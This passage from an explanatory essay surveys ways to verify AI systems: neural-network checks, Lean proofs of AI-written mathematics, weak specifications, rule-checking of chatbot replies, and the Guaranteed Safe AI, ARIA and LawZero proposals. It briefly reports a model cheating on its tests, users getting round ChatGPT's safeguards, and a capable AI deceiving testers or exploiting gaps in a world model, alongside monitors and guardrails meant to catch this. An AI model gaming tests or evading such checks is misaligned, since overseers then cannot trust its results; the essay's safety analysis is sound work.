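Pessimists can point out that even these small networks took days of computing to check in 2017, and that computing time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Faster tools can check larger networks, but they still have limits. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers that developers had trained to be easy to verify. Even with 1,000 seconds for each check, the best tool ran out of time on 5% of them.

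Optimists reply that progress has been fast and that AI is starting to contribute to it. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, solved 3,108 problems. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If AI systems can write verifiers this good, researchers will try new methods much more quickly.

Developers can also make networks easier to verify by calculating interval bounds during training and favouring weights that keep them tight. Even crude bounds are then often good enough. However, this training reduces accuracy. One of the six classifiers labelled 83.5% of test photos correctly, and the tool could prove for 66% that no change of up to 2 parts in 255 would alter the correct label. When the developers trained a network of the same design to withstand changes of up to 8 parts in 255, its accuracy was only 57% and the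 proven share 35%.

Another way to check a network is to round its inputs, as Bak and Tran did, and run it on each possible rounded input. This works whatever the network's size or design. It suits control systems with only a handful of inputs, which include many safety-critical networks, but a chatbot can receive far too many different messages to check them all.

Progress of this kind helps much more with verifying larger networks than with deciding which properties to verify. A faster verifier would have proved the ten ACAS Xu properties sooner, but it would not have revealed the drone that turned back into an intruder's path, because none of the ten properties was about a whole flight.

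## Software and mathematics with computer-checked proofs

Even when nobody can verify an AI system itself, people can get a guarantee by checking what it produces. If an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, a small conventional program can check the proof. The guarantee then doesn't depend on how the AI works or whether it is trustworthy. AI systems have made such proofs much easier to obtain since 2025, and this is the optimists' strongest case. However, this approach covers only tasks with an exact specification, and both AI systems and experts make mistakes when translating what people want into a formal statement.

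### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in an exact language, so that a computer can check the proofs. The mathematician Tom Hales wanted one after referees spent years checking his proof about the densest way to pack spheres and still could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Many mathematicians now use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013.

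Lean can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2*k* and 2*m*, and the proof must give a number whose double is their sum. If that number is *k* + *m*, Lean checks that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*) and accepts the proof. Lean would reject the proof if it gave *k* + *m* + 1 instead. The accepted proof covers every pair of even numbers.

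Longer proofs can have millions of steps, and people use other programs, including AI systems, to find them. Nobody has to trust these programs, because a part of Lean called the kernel accepts a finished proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. A mistake in the kernel could let a false theorem through, but the kernel is small enough for experts to read closely, and other programmers have written independent checkers. Users also have to check that the author has not added assumptions or used Lean's "sorry" keyword, which allows a step to be left unproved.

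The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because the kernel only has to check a proof, not find one. An AI may never find a proof, but until it does, the user knows that the program is unverified.

### Verified software before AI

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, reported a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification describes. The core has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time to build tools for it. It ruled out crashes and many common security faults for every input, but assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of low-level code worked correctly.

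A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a correct program. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that most of its stages preserve the program's meaning. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers with random programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including many in the most widely used compilers. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found errors in its unverified parts, but none in the verified ones. This is strong evidence that proofs prevent errors in practice.

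*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, reported 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Some of the bugs could crash a server or give users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and the researchers built a tool for testing those places that could detect 13 of the 16. Testing was still necessary, but the proofs had greatly reduced the amount of code to test.

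### Programs and proofs written by AI

Writing proofs took so much work that most software developers did not use this method. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do the work. They collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write code that provably meets them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a language in which an automatic prover fills in many of the proof steps, and Verus is a verification tool for the language Rust. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference to the results.

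Bursuc and colleagues also reported that success on an older, easier test, in which models restore missing hints to a Dafny program, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every task that at least one model solved, and that the best single model reached about 89%.

The higher figure applies to users who can run several models, because the checker identifies which attempt succeeded. This is an advantage over voting, which requires correct answers to outnumber wrong ones. If a model has a 27% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 96% of the time (1 − 0.73<sup>10</sup>). The gain is smaller in practice because the model fails some tasks on every attempt.

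In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a group of its agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts concluded that the translation worked, and by November Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. By 2 October its prover had also formalised the proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026).

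Klein's team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, 13 million lines would take 1,300 person-years. This comparison is crude, because AI systems may write much longer proofs than necessary, and proofs in number theory differ from proofs about software. But even if people needed only a tenth as many lines, the work would take 130 person-years.

Making proofs easier to write doesn't reduce the work of deciding what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one sentence, while the specification of the seL4 kernel has nearly 5,000 lines. As proofs take less effort, people who want verified software will spend a growing share of their time writing and reviewing specifications.

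### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems, largely the work of an unreleased model. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the main results, about 42%, had Lean proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts by problem and reports Lean proofs for 127 of the 372, about a third.

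Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 others. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one with a formal proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

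Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have not been formalised, which are the majority, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that unformalised results might contain errors. For an earlier, smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

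Reviews by people or AI systems are a poor substitute for a formal proof. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that one of its model's proofs was wrong, after first considering it likely to be correct (OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026)). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes eleven OpenAI preprints in which an AI checking tool called OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes that the company's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived. In another case, leading AI models checked an early draft of a number theory proof twelve times without finding an error, and OSVerify then found one. Reviewers who find no mistakes can't be sure that there are none, whereas the kernel accepts a proof only after checking every step.

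Checking proofs keeps out false results, but it doesn't ensure that an AI will solve a problem. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and claimed results on roughly 9% of them. A failed attempt in mathematics wastes only computing time, but an airline whose chatbot could answer 9% of questions would still need nearly all of its staff.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what people intended. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

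*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary review of 201 main results from 173 of OpenAI's Lean projects. It describes a manuscript that claims a two-dimensional shape with certain properties exists, but the Lean version doesn't require the shape to be two-dimensional. OpenAI had disclosed this omission, but GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported a match when the researchers had it compare the two versions with access to the whole project. The researchers mostly compared the Lean statements with descriptions in OpenAI's code, so their review doesn't confirm that the other results match the manuscripts.

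People also make such mistakes when they write formal statements by hand. AI audits of the *Annals* dataset found mistakes in 11 of 50 theorem statements that people had formalised and reviewed. For seven other papers, the audits found that the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. In a larger collection of formalised conjectures, contributors had made 511 corrections to 3,604 statements.

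AI systems can therefore help to correct specifications as well as write proofs, and they are becoming fairly good at translating informal statements into formal ones. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), experts judged 473 of 494 items that AI agents had translated from research papers into Lean to be faithful to the source. The other 21 had also passed Lean's checks, so an airline that relied on such translations would still need someone to read them.

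That person can skip most of the proof. To find the missing condition in the two-dimensional example, a reader would need to look at only 24 of the 4,550 definitions, theorems and other declarations in the project files behind the theorem. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a similar finding for another set of AI-written results, in which the statements that people had to review were a small fraction of the proof.

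A translation into Lean can also state the claim correctly but change the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a false proof. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative when *x* is 0. ChatGPT was supposed to translate this proof into Lean but instead wrote a correct one using the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the new proof, although the user's proof was wrong.

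Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In one step, the bound claimed in OpenAI's paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

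This mismatch matters to mathematicians, who want to learn from the written argument and reuse its steps. It would hardly matter to an airline, which needs its refund program to be correct but doesn't need to understand the proof. The other mismatch, between the formal statement of the refund rules and the real rules, would harm the airline.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

A specification can also be exact but too weak. Suppose the airline wants a program that sorts refund claims by amount, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order. Lean would accept a very short proof of this.

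The obvious repairs leave gaps of their own. For the input 3, 1, 3, each specification below except the last permits a wrong output:

| Specification | Wrong output it permits |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order and contains the same values as the input | 1, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each value as often as the input does | None |

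The last specification allows only 1, 3, 3, but it doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tried every order of the list until it found the right one would meet the specification, even though 20 different amounts can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways.

Weak specifications are more dangerous when an AI writes the code. A human programmer given the first specification knows what sorting is and will ignore the loophole. But if developers train an AI by rewarding accepted proofs, the training favours whatever program is easiest to prove correct, which may be the one that returns nothing. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tests, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

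"Give sound medical advice" is much harder to specify than sorting. A developer could require that the system never recommend more than the maximum dose on a drug's label, which is exact enough for a proof. But a system that recommends nothing would pass, like the empty list. To exclude it, the specification would have to require a treatment whenever a patient needs one, and therefore define "needs". Medical guidelines can do this for some diagnoses, but the diagnosis depends on symptoms that patients describe in their own words or may forget to mention. The guidelines for two illnesses can conflict when a patient has both. Two patients with the same illness may also reasonably want different advice, if only one would accept severe side effects for a longer life.

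The developer could define sound advice as whatever most of a panel of doctors would approve. This definition could support a statistical guarantee but not a proof, because nobody can write an exact formula for what the panel would approve. The developer could still prove parts of the system correct, such as the code that calculates doses from body weight or checks drugs against a list of dangerous combinations.

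### Checking a chatbot's answers against written rules

Amazon Web Services offers a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which checks a chatbot's answers against written rules. A company uploads its rules, and a language model turns them into logical formulas, which staff can inspect and correct. When the chatbot replies to a customer, language models translate the conversation into the same logical terms. A conventional program called a solver then determines whether the reply follows from the rules, contradicts them or is merely compatible with them.

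For example, the airline's bereavement rule might become "if *travel completed*, then not *refund allowed*". If a customer writes "I have already flown. Can I still claim?" and the chatbot says yes, the translation sets both *travel completed* and *refund allowed* to true. This contradicts the rule, so the airline can block the reply before the customer sees it. If the translation is right, this check would stop a reply like the one that misled Moffatt.

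The solver's step is as reliable as a proof, but the translation is not. Suppose the customer writes "I got back yesterday" and the translation leaves out that the trip is over. The solver then receives only the fact that the chatbot has allowed a refund, which is compatible with the rule because customers who haven't flown can get one. The airline could prevent this mistake by showing customers only replies that follow from the rules, but this would also block correct replies whenever the translation leaves out a fact they depend on.

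The tool also can't check anything the formulas leave out. If the rules don't cover how long payments take, the chatbot can promise the money by Friday without contradicting them. Errors in the formulas are easier to deal with than errors in translation, because staff can review the rules once but don't have time to review the translation of every conversation.

To catch mistranslations, Amazon has several language models translate the same text and flags it as ambiguous if they disagree too much. This doesn't catch misunderstandings that all the models share. Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%, which is a measured success rate. The airline therefore gets at best a statistical guarantee about the whole tool, and it would have to test the tool on its own customers' questions to learn how strong that guarantee is.

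The tool, like a second chatbot that checks the first, could make wrong replies much rarer, but it would help less if it made the same mistakes as the chatbot. For example, an unusual description of a trip can confuse both the chatbot and the models that translate its reply.

### Which tasks suit checked proofs

Computer-checked proofs work best when people can state the requirement exactly, check the result before they use it, and wait or do without it if no one has found a proof. Mathematics, compilers, encryption and the cores of operating systems meet these conditions. Most business software meets them only partly. An airline can prove that its booking system never sells the same seat twice, but not that customers will find the system easy to use.

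Developers can use proofs for more tasks by having an AI write a program once instead of making each decision itself. The airline could ask an AI to write a refund program and prove that it follows the fare rules. Staff would review the formal version of the rules, and no AI would then take part in a payment. A new version of the AI model could not change the outcome, and neither could a customer's wording, since customers would fill in a form. The airline would lose the chatbot's ability to handle requests that nobody had anticipated, which is the main reason to use a language model.

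Checked proofs can't currently guarantee that an AI gives good advice, summarises a document fairly or judges correctly whether a customer's situation counts as a bereavement, because nobody can state exactly what a correct result is. Even when the goal of a physical task can be stated exactly, the proof still depends on a description of the surroundings, as it did for the drones. To prove that a water tank never overflows, engineers need a mathematical description of the pump, the pipes and the rain as well as a correct control program.

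## The proposal for AI with quantitative safety guarantees

In 2024, seventeen researchers proposed that AI systems in dangerous roles should act only after a program has checked, against a mathematical model of their surroundings, that the risk of harm is acceptably low. Such a guarantee can cover what happens in the physical world as well as what a program outputs. But a proof that the risk is one in a million gives little assurance if there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. Engineers could plausibly use the approach for part of a power grid, but nobody knows how to model the people who talk to a general-purpose chatbot. The British research agency ARIA and the Canadian nonprofit LawZero have tried to develop ideas of this kind. By late 2026 they had published plans and mathematical arguments, but neither had announced an AI system with such a guarantee.

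### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) starts from the weakness of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper gives bridges as an example of how to do better. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of engineering has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

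"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls a system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally after public debate about how much risk people will tolerate. The verifier is a program that checks whether the system meets the specification in the modeled world. Its result can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing time. "Guarantee" is too strong a word for such an estimate, because it can still be very inaccurate when someone has to act on it.

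For example, an AI system might help balance Britain's power grid, whose alternating current has a frequency of 50 hertz. The frequency drops when customers use more power than the power stations supply and rises when they use less. Suppose the system chooses how strongly a set of batteries responds to these changes, and the specification requires the frequency to stay within 0.5 hertz of 50. In the world model, batteries with the chosen settings halve any deviation each second, while changes in supply and demand add at most 0.2 hertz. If the deviation is now 0.5 hertz or less, a second later it will be at most 0.25 + 0.2, or 0.45 hertz. The same calculation applies to every later second, so the frequency never leaves the permitted range.

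This short proof covers every sequence of changes that the model allows, far more than anyone could test. But if two power stations fail in the same second and shift the frequency by 0.3 hertz, a deviation of 0.5 could grow to 0.55. The proof would contain no mistake, but it would not cover this case because the engineers had left double failures out of the model.

Without a world model, engineers can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. The ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks described only this relationship, so proving them did not rule out near collisions.

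A realistic model of the grid would include probabilities, such as for the weather. Nobody can give a reliable probability for some other events, such as how an attacker will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore allow the model to contain a set of possibilities, each of which the verifier has to check. They suggest treating people the same way. The model needn't predict when customers will boil their kettles if it can set an upper limit on how much power they could draw. A higher limit is safer but rules out more plans, and if the model allows every customer to switch on everything at once, no plan will pass.

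### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | People's intuitive judgements | Improvised tests |
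| 2 | A machine-learned model that people can test against their own models | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | A model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | A model proved to follow from the laws of physics | Logical rules, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | An automated search for failures |
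| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what is still unchecked |
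| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people need to read only the short program that checks the proof, such as Lean's kernel.

The proof about the batteries reaches level 10 for the verifier but only level 3 for the specification. Its world model is also at level 3, if experts have audited the limit of 0.2 hertz. A high level in one column can't make up for a low one in another. If the limit came from a simulator that nobody could interpret, the proof would be just as short and readable but much less informative about the grid.

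Levels 0 and 5 for the world model both mean having no model, but at level 5 none is needed. For example, a proof that a program sorts every list correctly is at level 5 because it holds whatever the world is like. Engineers can mix levels within one system, using strict models of the sensors and looser ones of the customers.

### Running the grid with a fallback

An AI system for the grid could work in five steps, repeated every half-hour:

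1. The AI proposes battery settings. Nobody needs to know how it arrived at them.
2. The verifier works out whether the frequency stays within its limits under every pattern of demand and breakdowns that the model allows.
3. If the verifier finds a proof, or a risk below the accepted limit, the new settings take effect.
4. If it finds neither in time, a backup controller takes over. This is a simpler program that engineers have verified in advance.
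5. Throughout the half-hour, a monitor compares the grid's measurements with the model's predictions and switches to the backup if they disagree.

The backup is essential because the operator can't simply turn off the grid, just as a passenger can't safely turn off a self-driving car on the road. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that backups for cars should meet a more limited specification and rely on weaker assumptions. The grid's backup might disconnect some customers to prevent a total blackout. This behavior would be unacceptable as a daily routine but easier to guarantee.

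With a sound backup, failing to find a proof costs money but doesn't endanger anyone. Frequent failures could still make the AI pointless. If the verifier approves only one plan in ten, the grid will run on the simpler program most of the time.

### When the world model is wrong

The verifier calculates the chance of harm on the assumption that the world model is right. The operator needs to know the overall chance, which also includes harm that happens because the model is wrong:

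*P*(harm) = *P*(model wrong) × *P*(harm if wrong) + *P*(model right) × *P*(harm if right)

No probability exceeds 1, so dropping the second factor in the first product and the first factor in the second product can only make the total larger. This gives a simple upper limit:

*P*(harm) ≤ *P*(model wrong) + *P*(harm if right)

Suppose the verifier proves that, if the model is right, the chance of a blackout over a year is at most one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that matters. The chance of a blackout is then at most 1% + 0.0001%, or about 1 in 100. Reducing the proved risk to one in a billion lowers this limit only from 1.0001% to 1.0000001%, whereas halving the chance of an omission nearly halves it.

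The true risk may be well below 1 in 100, because an omission doesn't always cause a blackout. If only one omission in a hundred causes one, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, which is still a hundred times the figure in the proof.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the same formula to examine fears that the Large Hadron Collider might threaten humanity. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. They divide the possible flaws into errors in the theory, the model and the calculations. Calculation errors are common. Studies of hospitals, for example, suggest that 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. A proof checker nearly eliminates errors in the calculations,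 but it can't show whether two power stations ever fail together.

The risk from errors in the model also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model stays safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is one in a million per half-hour, the probability for a year (17,520 half-hours) is at least 98.3%. They suggest verifying the system for short periods and renewing the approval each time. This makes each proof easier, but it reduces the risk over the year only if engineers use what they observe to correct the model.

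The monitor can help more. If it detects 99 out of 100 of the model's errors early enough for a perfect backup to take over, the first term of the limit falls from 1% to 0.01%. A second, independent world model could also help, but if engineers built it from the same records, it would probably leave out the same things.

The hardest part is estimating how likely the model is to be wrong. Grid operators can count how often events outside the model have occurred. By the rule of three, 3,000 days (about eight years) without such an event would support a claim that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 per day. Supporting a claim of one in a million this way would take over 8,000 years. For such low figures, operators need other reasons to trust the model, such as well-tested laws of physics. Even with a proof, engineers therefore still face the limits of testing unless they know the system's surroundings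 unusually well.

### The claim that only proof can control advanced AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go much further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that the only way to guarantee safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is to build it so that it provably meets people's requirements. A very intelligent system might find a gap in any filter and deceive any tester, but it can't do what is mathematically impossible. They believe that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to set exact limits on what an AI may do. People could then require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a proof of safety with each action it recommends.

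The proofs would also cover the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. In the plan Dalrymple and colleagues describe, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors that provably reveal tampering, then combine them into larger systems.

Intelligence can't defeat a valid proof, but the proof makes an outcome impossible only in the model. A system trying to cause a blackout needs to find just one thing the engineers left out, and a more intelligent system is better at finding it. With an ordinary grid controller, an omission causes harm only by bad luck, but with an AI that searches for omissions, the probability of harm if the model is wrong could be close to 1. The model of an AGI's surroundings is also more likely to be wrong, because it has to cover far more. The claim that proof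 is the only path therefore depends on making world models nearly complete, which a proof can't do by itself.

### Objections about physics, biology and people

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, names a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques.

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain design errors but proved nothing about the landing. According to figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. He expects guarantees to cover only rough approximations of the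 physical world over short periods.

This objection is serious for Tegmark and Omohundro's claim but weaker for the narrower proposal. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. For a grid, a rough approximation that holds for half an hour may be enough, especially with a monitor and a backup.

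Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since critics can ask about double failures only if they can see the limit of 0.2 hertz. But they go too far in suggesting that if nobody can build an accurate enough model, presumably no method can ensure safety. Waymo's crash record supports a claim about injuries without a model of why other drivers behave as they do. The claim assumes only that future driving will resemble past driving.

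They also reply that an AI has to predict the world accurately to carry out a dangerous plan, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models must be too. However, the AI needs to predict only the results of one plan that works, while the verifier needs to cover every plan it might approve. The AI's predictions may also be stored in its weights in a form people can't read.

Biology is much harder to model than a grid. One of the paper's examples is an AI that verifies, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. Dickson objects that this would require predicting a new virus's effects on the human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would need "like a thousand years of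 progress in microbiology".

The objection doesn't apply to a more modest use, a DNA-synthesis machine that provably won't make certain known pathogens. Engineers can list the forbidden sequences and prove that the machine's software checks every order against the list. They don't need a model of the body. The guarantee would not cover a new virus or a dangerous sequence altered enough to escape the check.

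Predicting how people will respond to an AI is harder still. A grid model can limit how much power customers use without predicting what they will do, but this doesn't work for conversation. If the model allows people to respond to a message in any way, every message could lead to harm, so the verifier must block them all. If it allows only some responses, someone has to know which responses are impossible. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce such a model of human psychology, and how much valuable work would be left if people used AI only where they could verify its results. The remaining work would not currently include open-ended advice.

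Dickson also doubts that engineers can obtain the data that even a perfect model would need. Google's map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that no one can tell from the laws of physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. The data for a power grid are much easier to obtain, since meters already measure most of what a model of the grid requires. But meters can fail and attackers can falsify readings, so the model has to include those possibilities.

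He also objects that buyers can't confirm that a proof describes the machine in front of them, and this problem affects narrow uses too. Someone could change a chip in a DNA-synthesis machine, and a person using a chatbot over the internet has no way to inspect the hardware it runs on. Hardware that reveals tampering would help, but buyers would still have to trust whoever made and inspected it. A grid operator can manage this risk better, because it owns its controllers and can send people to examine them.

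Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that planning for a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still fits reality. The monitor can't detect an error in something that nobody measures.

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, budgeted £59 million for its programme on this approach, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024, led at first by David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Teams would develop tools for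 writing models and checking proofs, train AI systems to use the tools, and apply the results.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the next phase of the training work, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to the tools.

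Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since taken over the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives a further reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, and it now starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

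A programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA set a good precedent for this. Its verified components, including the seL4 operating-system core, withstood sustained attack by testers, even on a helicopter that carried people. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight new projects to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code that runs on millions of Android devices.

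Control of physical systems is a later goal. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and engineers would certify their combined behaviour. A direct proof that a neural network keeps a real grid stable may be infeasible, so the programme aims to use a second network to find a "certificate", a mathematical quantity that is hard to find but much easier to check. In the battery example, the deviation from 50 hertz serves as the certificate, because a single line of arithmetic shows that it never exceeds 0.5. A real grid has many interacting parts, and someone would have to find a suitable combination of their states to use as the certificate.

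The change of direction supports both sides. As optimists predicted, AI made proofs easier, and it did so sooner than the programme's founder had expected. But the programme turned first to software, which requires modelling much less of the physical world. Dalrymple said that software offers faster feedback and that AI was leaving less time to make a difference. ARIA did not cite failed attempts at world modelling as a reason. Still, the programme has not yet tested the most doubtful part of the proposal on a large physical system.

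The May 2026 plan aims for working demonstrations before the end of 2027. So far, ARIA can cite funded projects, tools under development and a precedent from DARPA. It has not shown an AI-controlled grid, or any other large physical system, running under such a guarantee.

### LawZero's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, founded LawZero in 2025 to develop a system called Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and doesn't choose actions. A grid operator could use it to estimate the risk of a blackout if a controller carries out a plan, and block the plan if the risk is too high. The predictor would serve as both a world model and a verifier, but it would give an estimated probability instead of a proof.

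Such a system is useful only if it answers honestly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, worry that AI systems learn unintended goals by imitating people or seeking their approval. They propose that, before training, a program label most text as a claim that someone made, so that "an engineer wrote that the line is safe" doesn't count as proof that the line is safe. Developers would then reward the predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, not for what happens after someone uses its answers. A predictor that causes a blackout by calling a bad plan safe would get no reward for it during training.

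A separate program, the guardrail, compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. Suppose the predictor estimates the chance of a blackout at 1 in 1,000 if the controller carries out the plan and 1 in 10,000 if it doesn't. The plan raises the odds about tenfold, so a guardrail that allows at most a twofold increase would block it.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. If 20 answers all had to be too low, and each independently had a 10% chance of being too low, the probability would be 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Training might still favour such a pattern by accident, so the theorem has to assume that dangerous predictors are rare to begin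 with and that training doesn't concentrate on them.

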